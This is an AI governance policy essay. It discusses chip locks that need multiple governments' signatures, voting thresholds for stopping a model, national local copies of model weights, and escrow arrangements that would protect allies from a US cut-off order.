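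Model weights also differ from warheads in that they can be copied. A thief who copies readable weights gets them without any lock and can make as many further copies as they like, while one who steals a locked warhead must still defeat the lock and ends up with only one weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that releasing trained weights could also weaken controls on hardware. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* observes that developers have a commercial reason to spread their models.

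### Chips that need several governments' signatures

A lock on the chip would be harder for a thief to avoid, unless the thief could get other chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing an AI chip and a small security processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would enforce rules about the chip's use, such as letting it train a very large model only after the model had passed certain safety checks. The chip's owner could set the rules, or a group of states could set them jointly.

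Suppose five governments share control and any three can change the rules. Each government keeps a secret signing key, and every processor stores the five matching public keys. The old rule stays in force until the processor has verified signatures from three governments on a new one.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes requiring signatures from all members, or a large fraction of them, to change the rules on chips already in use. This could give weaker countries a lasting say, because a stronger partner could not change the rules alone. A country that makes its own chips could still leave by building new ones without the lock, but its partners would have time to react.

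The Center for Data Innovation argued that even close allies would resent an American off-switch in their chips. It pointed out that American officials had objected to Chinese cars and port cranes because China might disable them remotely. Requiring joint signatures partly addresses this objection, since an ally might accept the switch more readily if the United States could not use it alone.

Early versions of the lock may be less secure and support only simple rules. Even a perfect lock can only stop a chip from working; it cannot force a data centre to supply electricity or a developer to provide a model.

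### How many governments should have to agree

The number of signatures needed for a stop affects how often governments stop a model over a false alarm and how often they fail to stop one in a real emergency. Suppose five governments judge every alarm independently, and each votes for a stop in 2% of false alarms and fails to vote for one in 10% of real emergencies. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured governments' error rates.

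If any one government can stop the model, a false alarm leads to a stop unless all five judge it correctly, so the chance of a false stop is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If all five must agree, one mistaken government can prevent a needed stop, and the chance of missing it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If three votes are required, a false stop happens only when at least three governments make the same mistake. The chance of exactly three mistakes is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², or about 0.008%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three governments from five. The chances of four or five mistakes add almost nothing.

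In the last two columns of the table, the governments' judgments are not fully independent. In one alarm out of five, all the governments rely on the same report and give the same answer, right or wrong. Each government's error rate is unchanged.

| Votes needed | False stops, independent | Missed stops, independent | False stops, some shared errors | Missed stops, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
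| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 4 of 5 | Under 0.0001% | 8.1% | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| 5 of 5 | Under 0.0001% | 41% | 0.4% | 35% |

Shared errors make false stops about fifty times more common under the three-vote rule. If the governments always relied on the same report, every rule would give 2% false stops and 10% missed stops, the same as one government deciding alone. This is a realistic worry because the public case for the June order began with the findings of one company, Amazon. Five governments voting on Amazon's report alone would have known little more than one. Separate tests by their AI safety institutes would make the votes more independent.

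The best voting rule also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one alarm in twenty is real and the errors are independent. Requiring two votes is then better than requiring three if a missed emergency does more than about nine times as much harm as a false stop. Letting one government act alone is better than requiring two votes only if a missed emergency does about 3,900 times as much harm. Missing an engineered pandemic might do that much harm, but missing a typical theft of company data hardly would.

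The size of the group also matters. With the same independent error rates, if any one of Forethought's nine founders could stop a model, they would wrongly stop it in about 17% of false alarms. A ten-member group in which any three could act, as under the 30% rule, would do so in about 0.09% and would almost never miss a real emergency. A low threshold can work well if more than one government must act and they have separate evidence.

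However, governments also vote in their own interests. One might block a shutdown because its hospitals depend on the model, or support a shutdown because the developer competes with a company at home. Collecting votes also takes time. The allies could let any one government shut the model down for 72 hours, after which service would resume unless two others confirmed the order. False alarms would still interrupt service, but rarely for longer than that.

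### Why a vote on stopping does not protect access

None of these rules would have protected an ally in June. Suppose Japan held one of the five keys when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreigners. Japan could have used its key to stop the model for Americans as well, but it could not have restored service in Japan. The threat of a shutdown might make Washington hesitate, but carrying it out would also hurt Japan's other allies, and American officials might override the switch on servers in their own country.

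Requiring three votes for a stop would help only if the rule also prevented the United States from acting alone. The developer would still have to obey American law, so Congress would probably need to limit the Commerce Department's power to order a cut-off. Buying the same model through several cloud companies does not protect customers from such an order. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers of the major clouds lost the two models at the same time in June, because the order bound the developer.

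### Local copies

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that an ally wanting a model on its own machines store the weights of an open model, keep enough computing power to run it, and regularly practise changing over to it. They estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The computing power is essential, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running its Kimi K3 model. Governments should also download the weights before a crisis, because in July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on access to Chinese open-weight models.

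A national data centre may still depend on foreign partners. About 70% of the sovereign AI projects in an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. An ally that wants protection from an American order should therefore check who operates the machines and who can disable their software remotely.

Keeping a copy of a proprietary model creates a new risk of theft, unlike keeping a copy of an open model, which anyone can already download. If each site had an independent 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a year, adding five allied sites to one American site would raise the chance of at least one theft from 2% to about 11%. These numbers are also illustrative, but the risk rises with each added site because a single failure is enough, as it is when any one government can stop a model.

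Governments may be able to reduce the risk at each site. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that found it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of RAND's five security levels, the level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A well-guarded allied site could be safer than an ordinary commercial data centre, but it would still give thieves another place to attack.

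Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes other dangers from the American point of view. An enemy could attack the building. In March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The host country could also use its laws to demand data or change how the site operates, or use its control of the site as leverage in a dispute. That leverage is what an ally would gain from a local copy, though the copy would offer little protection if the ally could not resist an American order.

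A local copy of a proprietary model would also weaken the developer's ability to ban attackers. Anthropic could not close an account on a system run by a foreign ministry, so the ministry would have to monitor users and remove attackers itself. Without regular updates, the copy would fall behind the hosted version and keep any safeguards that attackers had learned to defeat.

### Escrow and vetoes

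Escrow could limit these problems by keeping the local copy locked until an ally needed it. The developer would encrypt the weights of each new version and store them on servers in, for example, the Netherlands. Five trustees would hold shares of the key, and any three could unlock the weights. If the United States cut off Dutch hospitals' access to the model for a reason outside an agreed list, the trustees could release the key and Dutch engineers could start the local copy.

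The choice of trustees would largely determine whom the arrangement protected. If American institutions held three of the five shares, the US government could block a release by ordering them not to take part. If they held only two, the three foreign trustees could release the model without American consent, perhaps without a good reason. The Commerce Department might also forbid the developer from depositing newer versions, because weights are the part of a hosted model that is easiest to restrict under export law.

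*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a nuclear precedent, the IAEA's fuel bank. The bank keeps low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for eligible countries that lose their normal supply and cannot replace it. This gives them less reason to build their own enrichment plants, so guaranteed supply can support non-proliferation. An escrow might similarly make an ally less eager to train a rival model. But an ally that received readable weights could keep and copy them after the dispute ended, whereas a reactor uses up its fuel.

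Before a release, a thief who broke into the Dutch servers would get only an encrypted file. The weights would be more exposed once the model started running. Confidential computing, which CNAS (2026) recommends for hiding allies' data from American cloud companies, could also hide an American developer's weights from the Dutch engineers. It would be less reliable against a government that possessed the chips and had plenty of time to attack them.

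Giving an ally a veto over cut-offs does not require making another copy of the model. The United States could agree by law or treaty not to disconnect the Netherlands as a whole without Dutch consent, while leaving the developer free to ban individual attackers. This would add no risk of theft if the weights stayed on American servers. But the United States could still break the agreement, and the Dutch would lose access to the model and have only a legal complaint. Running the model on Dutch servers, with chips that could not be disabled without a Dutch signature, would make the veto much stronger but would also bring back the risk of a local copy being stolen.

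An open-weight reserve is probably good enough for most hospitals and ministries, and a leak from it would not harm non-proliferation. Escrow of a leading proprietary model is easier to justify for a national cybersecurity agency, which may need abilities that open models do not yet have. Restricting escrow to a few such agencies would also leave fewer copies to guard.
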